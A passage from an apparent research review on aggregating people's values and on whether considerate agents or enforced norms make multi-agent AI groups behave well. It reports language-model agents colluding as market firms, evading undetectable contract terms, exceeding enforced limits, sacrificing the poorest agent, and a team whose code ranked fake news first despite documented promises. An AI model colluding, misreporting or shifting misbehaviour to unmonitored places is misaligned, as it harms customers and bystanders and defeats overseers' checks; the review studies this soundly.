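The register has a more basic limit, which is that it works because each picture shows one person. When a picture shows people who disagree, or a town has to choose one energy policy, not everyone can have their way, and somebody has to turn their different values into a single answer.

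### One consensus from many value systems

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, propose a general method for doing this, which Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, extend. They describe each person's value system by how far that person thinks each option promotes each value, and by how much each value matters to them. They first compute a consensus on what the options do for the values, and then one on how important the values are. Each time, they choose the consensus scores that minimise

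(sum of *w* × |person's score − consensus score|^*p*)^(1/*p*).

The sum covers every person and every item they score. The weight *w* is a person's influence, and the decision-maker chooses *p*, which must be at least 1. The method is called ℓp-regression because it fits numbers to data by minimising this kind of error. Existing algorithms can do this for any *p*.

The larger *p* is, the more a big disagreement counts compared with several small ones. If everyone has equal influence, the consensus on a single item is the median at *p* = 1 and the average at *p* = 2. As *p* goes to infinity, only the biggest disagreement counts, so the consensus lies halfway between the highest and lowest scores.

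In the photo club, eight people score free sharing at 3 and two score it at −3, while all ten score asking at 1. With these scores, the formula gives the following.

| *p* | Consensus on free sharing | Consensus on asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Share freely |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1 | Share freely |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | Always ask |
| Infinity | 0 | 1 | Always ask |

So a committee arguing about whether *p* should be 2 or 4 would really be arguing about whether agents have to ask permission.

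Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, and connect the latter with Rawls. These labels can be misleading. If four members objected instead of two, free sharing would total only 6, against 10 for always asking, but its median score would still be 3. So *p* = 2, not *p* = 1, agrees with the utilitarian sum here, because *p* = 1 follows the majority.

Using *p* = ∞ also differs from maximin, because it limits how far the consensus is from anyone's opinion, not how badly anyone fares. If the eight gained 9 from free sharing instead of 3, the midpoint would be 3 and the method would choose free sharing, even though the two would still lose 3 each.

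### What the choice of *p* does to real surveys

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, using estimated rankings of five values, such as cost-effectiveness and protecting the landscape, for 795 residents. Raising *p* from 1 to ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident's rank for a value and the consensus rank from 3 places to 2. The average gap rose by up to 8%, which seems a small sacrifice for including the minority.

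But at *p* = ∞ all five values tied for third place, so the most inclusive consensus gave the municipality no priorities. The consensus on which values support which policies was uninformative at both extremes. At *p* = 1 no value supported any policy, because no such link had majority support, and at *p* = ∞ every link scored exactly one half. The average was more informative, showing for example that 45% of residents connected leadership with having the municipality take charge.

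The second test used the same European survey questions on religion, divorce and same-sex parents that Serramia and colleagues used to choose norms. Its aim was a consensus among 34 countries, with each country weighted by population.

| *p* | Weight of religiosity | Weight of permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0.479 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.420 |

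The two values switch order between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. At *p* = ∞ the population weights have no effect, and the 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia, where 94% of people call religion important, and the Czech Republic, where 22% do. Another country would affect the figure only if its percentage rose above Georgia's or fell below the Czech Republic's.

Under both values, the consensus on whether same-sex couples make equally good parents went from slight approval at *p* = 1 to disapproval at *p* = ∞. The setting that is supposed to protect minorities thus gave more say to the countries most opposed to same-sex parents, and did nothing in particular for the couples. People with unusual opinions are sometimes also the people a decision could hurt, as in the photo club, but a method based only on distances between opinions can't detect when the two groups differ.

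*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) raises a related problem with averaging what people mean by a value. Two people may both rank security first, while one thinks it requires more guns and the other fewer. The consensus will also rank security first, but the averaged definition of security may suit neither of them. The paper suggests leaving out values that people interpret too differently, or splitting "security" into two values.

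They also propose judging a consensus by the decisions it leads to, and choosing the one whose actions are closest to those people would choose under their own value systems. This seems a better target, because people have to live with the decisions. The method is only a proposal so far, and the computation it needs grows with the number of possible actions.

### More than one agreement

People who disagree may not need a single consensus. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), each agent states its value system and how far it is willing to move from it. It then repeatedly shifts a little towards the agents within reach, while its original view pulls it back. Two agents stop influencing each other if the distance between them exceeds what either will tolerate. The agents eventually settle into separate groups, each with its own agreement.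 The society-learning algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also sorts agents into groups, but an agent can refuse to join one.

In data on 876 people from the Dutch energy survey, the number of groups depended on how much the agents would concede. At the most flexible setting, the agents formed one group. At the least flexible, they formed 45, many with only one member. A middle setting produced eight groups, one of which put becoming the country's sustainable energy provider at the top of its ranking, while another put it at the bottom.

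Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people ended up closer to their group's agreement than to a single consensus. This is unsurprising, because smaller groups can always find a position nearer to their members, and a group of one fits its member perfectly. It matters more whether the groups can then live by different rules. They can in the photo club, where the eight would agree on free sharing and the two on asking, and the total would be 26. The municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas, as the paper suggests, but only if people who agree live near one another.

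### Searching for norms that serve several groups

Norms can also treat groups within one system differently. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) adapts the tax society in which Montes and Sierra searched for the best tax rates, fines and shares of the common fund. In this version, the government wants equality, and four of the five wealth groups have their own aims.

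Their program, NOVA, searches much like Montes and Sierra's genetic algorithm, but it doesn't reduce the values to one score. It looks for sets of norms that no other set dominates, where one set dominates another if it serves every value at least as well and at least one better. In the photo club, asking only the two dominates both of the other practices. Neither free sharing nor always asking dominates the other, so if asking only the two weren't an option, somebody would have to choose between them. In NOVA, the citizens vote on the sets that remain.

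With all five values in play, the winning norms gave these results.

| Group | What it values | Score | Its tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Equality of wealth | 0.76 | None |
| Poorest fifth | A low tax rate for itself | 0.29 | 71% |
| Second fifth | Nothing in particular | None | 12% |
| Middle fifth | Fairness (tax evaders end up poor) | 0.80 | 27% |
| Fourth fifth | A large gain from the common fund | 1.05 | 44% |
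| Richest fifth | A large share of all wealth | 0.24 | 37% |

The poorest group asked only for a low tax rate and got the highest rate of all. This may be partly due to how the citizens vote. According to the paper, each citizen picks one norm at random and favours the solution that sets the highest figure for it, so a poor citizen who picks the tax norm would vote for a higher tax on the poor. If citizens had voted by their group's values, they might have chosen quite different norms from the same list.

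The published figures also break the scenario's rules. The chance of catching an evader should be at most 50%, but the winning norms set it at 96%. The groups' shares of the common fund should add up to 100% but come to 372%, so they may be relative weights.

In a simpler test with only two values, NOVA scored 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. Riad and colleagues compare this with the norms that Montes and Sierra found for equality alone and for fairness alone, each of which did much worse on the other value. But NOVA caught 92% of evaders, and it is much easier to keep evaders poor if nearly all of them pay the fine. The results therefore don't show that NOVA is better at reconciling the two values.

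The approach also assumes, as Riad and colleagues state, that the regulator knows every group's values, gives them equal priority and treats them as fixed. It further assumes that everyone in a wealth group wants the same thing, so the search doesn't account for a poor citizen who cares more about fairness than about tax. Still, letting the norms differ between groups is a good idea, because it allows the photo club to reach 26.

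### Whether one norm is unfair to a minority

Critics of uniform norms can point to the two members who each lose 3 so that the other eight can avoid a minor nuisance. Chopra and Singh, in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, hold that moral decisions depend on context as much as other decisions do, and a rule written in advance can't allow for every context.

The designer can reply that a norm can apply to everyone without treating everyone alike. The opt-out register is a single norm, and so is a fine with an exception for emergencies. The designer can also choose norms by maximin, which would protect the two even without a register, though each of the others would lose 2.

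This reply works only if the designer knows that the minority exists. Abia and colleagues use the example of participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on public spending. In Paris, about 6.5% of the population took part in 2023, and some studies suggest that participants in such schemes tend to be wealthier than average. A proposal to replace stairs with ramps matters a great deal to a few people and very little to everyone else, so it may fail even if all of those few vote. Abia and colleagues recommend giving minorities extra weight in such cases. A higher *p* can do this, but as the European survey showed, it favours whoever is furthest from the rest, so a designer should check who that is before raising it.

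A considerate agent might notice someone's objection even if its designer didn't anticipate that minority view. This is an advantage for people whose situations are too unusual for a survey to reveal, although they are also the hardest for an agent to understand.

### Whether case-by-case treatment is unpredictable and unequal

If agents decide case by case, they may treat two members who feel the same about photos differently because an agent recognised one member's objection and missed the other's. Woodgate and Ajmeri (*Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, 2022) call for consistent responses to dilemmas that involve several users, and want to achieve them by governing the whole system instead of looking at single agents' actions.

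The inconsistency gets worse as the number of agents grows. If five agents photograph the same person and each independently has a 10% chance of missing the objection, there is a 41% chance that at least one shares a picture. For someone in hiding, one picture may be enough to reveal their location. The errors will also probably affect some people more than others, since agents tend to know less about people who have left few records of what they want.

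Part of this objection is mistaken, because treating people differently when they want different things isn't unfair in itself. Always asking treats all ten members identically, but it makes eight of them worse off. Different treatment needs defending only when people want the same thing.

Defenders of case-by-case judgement can reduce that by having every agent use the same published method, including the numbers that decide close cases, such as *k* in Elessar. The same estimates would then always lead to the same decision. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that AI systems which shape social institutions must meet a standard of public justification, and a published method would help them do so. The paper also requires these systems to support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, so publishing the rule isn't enough to justify free sharing.

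But people can't learn from a published method what an agent believes about them. To predict how an agent will treat them, the two members would need to see its estimate of their wishes and be able to correct it. Correcting it is much like signing the opt-out register, so the main remaining difference between the approaches is how they treat people who have said nothing.

The club could combine the register with agents who look into everyone who hasn't registered. If each of the two objectors fails to register with probability 0.25, and an agent would recognise three out of four of the objections that the register missed, this would add 1.5 to the expected total, before subtracting the effort of looking. The agents would have about 8.5 people to look into, so it is worth doing only if the effort of learning about each one lowers the total by less than about 0.18.

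## Whether well-behaved agents or well-designed rules make a well-behaved group

The photo club's combined scheme needs agents that stay considerate when many of them work together and a rule that they follow, and neither is guaranteed. Researchers have begun to test both with groups of language-model agents, changing either the agents or the rules while keeping the other fixed.

### Aligned agents in a misaligned group

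Developers mostly train and test language models one at a time. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to follow a published document of principles, which it calls a constitution. A team of such models might behave at least as well as a single one, because its members can catch one another's mistakes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same tasks to a single model and to an "AI organisation" made up of several copies of that model in different roles. The main comparison changes how the agents work together but not how they were trained.

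Ten of the twelve tasks went to a consultancy. A client asks for a business plan, such as a way to make a bank's lending more profitable. Managers, specialists and interns email one another, and one agent writes the proposal. Each situation is modelled on a case in which a US agency punished a company. The researchers asked the single model to imagine a discussion among the same roles, so that role-playing alone wouldn't explain a difference. The other two tasks went to a software team, which had to build a news recommendation system using articles that included fake news, and design a policy for treating possible sepsis cases cheaply in intensive care. Language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. For the software, the researchers ran the code and counted fake articles and missed sepsis cases.

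With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than the single model on business goals and worse on ethics. The single model scored 2.92 points higher on the consultancy's seven-point ethics scale. It refused more often, and refusals get the top ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source agreed, giving the single model 0.72 out of 1 and the organisations 0.38.

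The transcripts suggest two reasons. Once a manager had divided up the work, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When agents did raise concerns, the others often ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Fake news made up 88% of the top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. Readers would get the fake news whether the cause was bad values or a misunderstanding between agents, and this case looks at least as much like a misunderstanding.

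*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the study in arguing that aligned systems can form problematic collectives. Similarly, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that competing agents that each pass an audit may still drift into collusion as they interact, and that testing each agent alone would not reveal this.

The evidence supports the claim that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group, but not that they always will. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished in two of the three settings.

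| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 (scale 0 to 1) | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but the two GPT models had no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when working alone, so its organisations had little room to score worse. GPT-5-mini's organisations had trouble sending emails in the right format.

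So in some tasks, better agents fixed most of the problem without any change to the organisation. The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies that varied in size and structure. Structure made little difference to the ethics score, whereas the score rose with the share of agents not instructed to ignore ethics. But changing who emails whom is a weak test of good rules. None of these organisations had to pass an enforced check on, say, the share of fake news before releasing its work, although the labels in the data would have made such a check easy.

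### Agents that care about the group's total

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that rules alone do not produce the best results a group could achieve. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested people produce good results. These rules can only depend on what somebody can observe and verify. If two firms' agents build software together, a contract can require both to contribute, but it may be impossible to verify how hard each one works.

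Suppose an agent's payoffs are as follows, with the contract already ruling out contributing nothing.

| | Other agent works hard | Other agent coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Work hard | 5 | 2 |
| Coast | 6 | 3 |

A self-interested agent coasts whatever the other does, so both get 3 when they could have had 5. A fine of more than 1 for coasting would solve this, but the contract can't detect coasting. Huang and colleagues' "prosocial" agent instead maximises

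own payoff + λ × the group's total payoff,

where λ says how much the agent cares about the group. If the other agent works hard, working hard is worth 5 + 10λ and coasting 6 + 8λ. If the other coasts, the figures are 2 + 8λ and 3 + 6λ. In both cases working hard is better once λ exceeds 0.5. A designer could therefore work out how much concern for others a given task requires.

Huang and colleagues prove that every available set of rules loses some welfare when agents are self-interested. They assume that, whatever the rules, there are some situations where such agents won't settle on the best outcome, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. They accept that the result fails if a contract can cover every relevant circumstance. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much rules fall short in practice.

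Its experiments vary both the agents and the rules, which is rare. Five models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, played versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for both players but risky if the other doesn't join in. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and some to maximise the group's, and gave others neither instruction. The agents had no contract, a contract they agreed on but nobody enforced, or one that a program enforced. The table gives the average results for the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, where 100 is the best possible total for the pair.

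| Instruction to agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Under the enforced contract, selfish agents fell about 60 points short of prosocial ones. In versions with no hidden effort, the gap was only 16 points and not statistically significant. Good rules can therefore largely replace good agents when the rules can cover everything that matters, but much less so when they can't.

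The bottom row is unsurprising, since the researchers told these agents to maximise what they then measured. The middle row weakens the paper's case. Agents with no instruction either way did badly without a contract but got close to the best total once they had agreed on one, even though nobody enforced it. Hidden effort was mostly a problem for agents told to be selfish. Perhaps ordinary agents need a readiness to keep their word rather than a general concern for the group's welfare.

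In a longer game, agents fished from a shared pond that refilled each month. Going from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the group's total gain by about 120 and made the pond last about four months longer. An unenforced contract raised the gain by only about 30. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 when the pond refilled at a steady rate, because the agents wrote limits that were far too cautious. When a limit was needlessly low, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the enforced limit in 28% of rounds.

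An agent can care about the group's total without modelling what its peers value. Everyone in these games wants more of the same thing, and Huang and colleagues chose games where the outcome with the best total is also fair and best for each player, so a disagreement like Frank and Harold's about privacy couldn't arise. The study supports concern for others, but it doesn't test whether agents would be good at finding out what others want.

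It is also unclear whether models have such concern by default. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how each of five models played with no contract and no instruction, and found it to be at or near zero for all but GPT-4o. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which recent models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that adds different cooperation mechanisms to such dilemmas, warns that prosocial prompts and training may fail under real incentives.

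Another familiar objection to prosocial agents is that others can exploit them. According to Huang and colleagues, even one defector can make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's code for a prosocial setting before agreeing to work together, a rule that would help prosocial agents work with each other. A less demanding option is to let agents leave. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites RepuNet, a 2025 system in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents had reputations and could cut their links to defectors.

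### Changing the rules and keeping the agents

Collusion between firms is the clearest case of agents doing what their principals want at everyone else's expense. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose there are two firms and two products, production costs nothing, and each product's price is 12 minus the total quantity. If the firms compete, each makes 4 of each product, the price is 4, and each firm earns 32. If each firm leaves one product to the other, it makes 6 of its own, the price rises to 6, and it earns 36. Firms can divide the market this way without communicating, and doing so raises their profits slightly while customers pay 50% more per unit.

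Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, put pairs of language-model firms in a repeated market of this kind. They used six pairings, three of identical models and three of different ones, and varied the rules while keeping the agents in each pairing the same. They ran each regime 90 times.

- With no governance, the firms had only the market's own incentives.
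- Under a "constitution", their prompts contained a written ban on collusion, with no consequences for breaking it.
- Under an "institution", a published set of rules listed the sanctions and the ways back to good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and another applied the listed consequences.

Severe collusion occurred in half of the ungoverned runs and in 5 of the 90 runs (5.6%) with the institution. The average level of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the study's scale. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

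This gives reason to doubt that the AI Village's ban on unsolicited email will work, since it was also just a line in a prompt. But Huang and colleagues' uninstructed agents mostly kept to contracts that nobody enforced, so unenforced rules sometimes work. One likely reason for the difference is that both players gain if both keep the contract, whereas a ban on collusion costs the firms money and helps customers who aren't in the game. The firms were also seeking profit, much like Huang and colleagues' selfish agents, who ignored unenforced contracts too. Either way, a rule that protects outsiders from agents with a strong motive to break it probably needs enforcement.

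The study never changes what the firms want, so it doesn't show how firms that cared about their customers would behave. It also leaves out the hard part of modelling other people's values, because customers all want lower prices.

Even enforced rules can have surprising effects. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested five rules for deciding who bears the loss when a group fails. Three agents share 12 units of resources and choose how much to put into a common fund. If the fund reaches a threshold within three rounds, the game ends well for whoever is left. Otherwise, the rule determines who is eliminated. Elimination stands in for something like shutting an agent down. Chen tried the rules in 228 combinations of resources and thresholds, with groups made up of each of seven models, in 33,924 games. Within each group of models, only the rule changed.

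The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated for four of the seven models.

| Model | Nobody until the end, then everyone | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. A designer who tested rules on only one model could therefore pick the worst rule for agents running on another.

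Chen emphasises the rules because switching between them changed a model's elimination rate by 22 to 58 percentage points. But in the same data, switching between the seven models under a fixed rule changed the rate by 31 to 68 points, so on these figures the choice of agents mattered at least as much.

The rule that removes the poorest agent was not clearly the safest for any model. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10. The two richer agents could reach it without the poorest, but if they hold back in the first round, the rule removes the poorest agent and they lose nothing. Depending on the model, an agent with the fewest resources was eliminated in 30% to 87% of the games under this rule.

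Chen then deleted the sentence stating that the poorest agent would be eliminated, but kept the rule in force. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the elimination of the poorest fell from 81% to 22%. In three-round games it fell only from 87% to 65%, because the agents saw who had been eliminated and worked out the rule. Publishing norms clearly therefore spares newcomers from guessing, but if a rule specifies a victim, agents can also learn from it whom they can sacrifice.

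In the same set of tests, Chen also changed the agents, replacing their goal of surviving and becoming the richest with a cooperative one. The rule still named the poorest agent. Elimination of the poorest fell from 87% to 68%, almost the same improvement as hiding the name produced over three rounds. Neither change came close to solving the problem. The obvious remedy is a different rule, and for GPT-5.1 the safest of the five rules was to eliminate nobody until the end.

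### Norms from a search and norms from a vote

A designer who can't predict which rules will work can let a computer try many of them, as Montes and Sierra did for taxes. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, did this with rules in plain English. Six agents, all running on the model GPT-OSS-120B, form two teams on a small grid and gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so an agent can save itself by sabotaging another. The agents stay the same and only the shared list of rules changes. Each run gets a score, which can't fall below zero:

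score = 0.5 × project completion + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict.

The search ran for 30 rounds on three populations of ten constitutions, with a language model revising the promising ones. The winning constitution had seven rules in order of priority, starting with "Deposit First", which requires agents to hand in useful materials immediately. Kumar and colleagues compared it with three other constitutions, in ten runs each.

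| Constitution | Score | Project completion | Conflict | Share of actions spent on communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and look after yourself | 0 | 26% | 100% | 10% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 55% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 1% |

The winning constitution scored close to the maximum of 0.6, more than twice as high as "helpful, harmless and honest". Its agents built more, which accounts for the entire difference. Two of the six agents survived under each constitution, because the overseer always removes the other four. Both constitutions also prevented all conflict, even though "helpful, harmless and honest" is only three vague principles. But those principles didn't specify what to do next, so the agents spent most of their turns sending messages about it.

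The comparison also favours the search because it could try out rules in the same game later used to test them. Claude had one attempt, and the prompt printed in the paper describes the game but not the scoring formula. Nobody has yet shown that "Deposit First" would help in a different game. A different score might also have rewarded nastier rules, since even this one gives no weight to whether contributions were freely made or whether the eliminated agents had a fair chance.

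In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the agents make the rules themselves. They fish from a shared lake without being told how their catch affects future fish stocks, and may punish others at some loss to themselves. After each round, they can learn from their more successful peers, and they propose and vote on a norm for the group. The researchers switched the peer learning and the norm voting on and off, with ten runs for each combination of model, environment and starting attitudes. The models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. A run ended when the fish ran out, the first agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

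| Channels available | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Learning from peers only | 17.6 |
| Voting on a norm only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 (implied by the published averages) |

Voting on a norm helped a good deal. Learning from peers hardly helped on its own and seems to have done some harm when added to voting, perhaps because the fisher who does best in the short run is often the one overfishing the lake. But the benefit of voting depended on the agents. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' groups lasted 32.3.

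Gupta and colleagues also varied the agents' attitudes by starting them with a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or one about catching as much as possible. With voting alone, groups that started selfish lasted 38.2 rounds, compared with an average of 27.1. In a wider test of seven models where fish were plentiful, the mix of altruists and egoists explained about 2% of the variation in survival, and the choice of model about 28%. Altruists running on the smaller models sometimes caught so little that they starved. More concern for others wouldn't have fixed this, because these agents already meant well but misjudged what the group needed.

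### Sanctions need something to check

In the Cournot market, enforcement worked on evidence that anyone could see. Many rules concern things that are harder to observe, and then the size of the penalty may not matter. As with tax evasion, the expected penalty depends on the chance of detection, which has two parts:

chance of detection = chance of an audit × chance that the audit can identify the violation.

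In the example with two firms, dividing the market earns each firm 4 more per round than competing. A fine of 20 deters them if audits happen half the time and identify collusion half the time, since the expected penalty is then 5. If the audits identify collusion only 30% of the time, the expected penalty is 3 and collusion is still profitable. If they can never identify it, no fine will deter the firms, however large.

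Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tests this in a simulated society where agents repeatedly report what they have seen and some would gain by misreporting. The simulation varies how often an auditor inspects reports, whether an inspection can expose a false report, and how severe the sanction is. Han concludes that sanctions change behaviour only where violations can be checked, and are otherwise just statements of a norm.

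Most of Han's paper is about how groups pool information. In one task, agents hold 16 clues to a puzzle with 12 possible answers. Copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed a procedure that checked each reported clue and put all the clues in one table. They beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which worked without the procedure, by 58 percentage points. When the procedure gave agents only some of the clues, accuracy fell as low as 26%. This shows that good rules can make up for weaker agents when everyone wants the right answer but nobody has all the facts. It is little evidence about agents whose principals want different things.

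The point about checking does carry over, and it leads designers to write cruder rules. A program can check the email log to see whether an agent has written to a stranger, but it can't check whether the agent sincerely thought the stranger would be pleased. A designer who needs an enforceable norm will therefore tend to ban all unsolicited email, even when the recipient would welcome it. Likewise, a program can check a photograph for unblurred faces, but it can't check whether Charlie's agent properly considered the woman in hiding.

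Agents can also shift their bad behaviour to where it isn't monitored. Huang and colleagues' enforced contracts required selfish agents to cooperate. The agents did so in 82% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but then saved effort where the contracts couldn't detect it. Human-style supervision by other agents doesn't reliably prevent this. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, even when it conflicted with their own work. A rule that all work must be approved before release can therefore be fully enforced while reviewers check almost nothing.

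### Are these really two different things?

The distinction between changing the agents and changing the rules is less clear in these experiments than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues create a prosocial agent by adding a line to its prompt that tells it to maximise the group's total, which they treat as a change to the agent. Kumar and colleagues also add lines to the prompt, telling every agent to be helpful, but they call these lines a constitution and treat them as a change to the rules. An instruction that every agent in a system receives is a prescriptive norm by any ordinary definition, so one could fairly describe Huang and colleagues' best result as a success for a very simple norm.

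A cleaner test would train the model to have concern for others and keep the norms outside it. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 comes closest, since the prompts and organisations stayed the same. But the two models differ in many ways besides their ethics, including how well they do their tasks.

There is also a limit to how much anyone should read into particular numbers, because most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and results varied greatly between models. The findings most likely to last are those whose explanation doesn't depend on the model. For example, a penalty can't apply to what nobody can detect, and an agent can't protect an interest that its part of the task never mentions.

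With that caution, the results are fairly consistent. Aligned agents formed a worse-behaved group where the work was split up and nothing in the rules kept the ethical constraints in view. Rules worked best where violations were visible and had consequences. Where behaviour was hidden, the agents' own dispositions mattered most. The researchers disagree less than their slogans suggest. Huang and Jin argue that mechanism design is not enough, but they also belong to the team of Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, which holds that aligned individuals are not enough and that groups need design as well.

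### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies uses the same setting to compare designed norms with agents that model their peers' values. Huang and colleagues come closest, but their prosocial agents have no differing values to model. Chen changes both rules and goals in one game, but none of the goals requires agents to work out what their peers value. The Elessar experiment had agents that weighed people's different preferences, but no well-designed norm to compare them with.

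The basic experiment would have four groups, all running on the same model.

| | No designed norms | Designed and enforced norms |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use only their own user's values | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Agents estimate and weigh others' values | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Suppose the people affected rate the results at 40 out of 100 for group 1, 65 for group 2 and 60 for group 3. If the effects of the two improvements added up, group 4 would score 85. A score near 65 would mean that considerate agents add little once the norms are good, and a score above 85 would mean that each improvement makes the other more useful. Comparing only groups 2 and 3 couldn't distinguish these possibilities.

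The people in the experiment would have to want different things. Photo sharing would be a suitable setting, with principals who differ about privacy, a few bystanders who have no agent, and at least one person whose interests are unusual and serious. The score should be based on what these people value and include the worst-off person's result as well as the total. Otherwise, the experiment could repeat the weakness of telling agents to maximise a total and then judging them by that same total.

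Neither the agents nor the norm designer should be told people's true values, either. The agents in group 3 would estimate them from behaviour and messages. The designer of group 2's norms would get a survey of similar people and would have to finalise the norms before seeing the test situations. An extra version of group 3 could give the agents everyone's true values. If it did much better than the ordinary version, the agents' main problem would be learning what people want. If it did no better, the problem would be how they weigh those wants or act on them.

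Han's method suggests a further control: break the component that supposedly produces the benefit and see whether the benefit disappears. The researchers could give considerate agents the value profiles of the wrong people. If the group did just as well, the agents would have been helping through general caution or politeness, and modelling anyone's values would have added nothing. The equivalent test for norms is to keep the written rules but switch off enforcement, as in the Cournot study.

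It would also help to know why the agents behave well. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that cooperate because it benefits them from agents that give weight to others' welfare for its own sake, and proposes varying the situation until the two would act differently. They would do so when dealing with a stranger whom they will never meet again and who can't reward or report them. The stranger's position would resemble that of a bystander in a photograph.

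Finally, some of the agents should be selfish, and some people should exaggerate what they care about, as Harold might. Some violations should be easy to check and others impossible. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) has a useful test of this kind, in which one member of a cooperating group keeps free-riding and offers to pay the leader. Considerate agents might take the free-rider's side of the story too seriously, and an enforcement system would no longer enforce the rules if its leader accepted the money.
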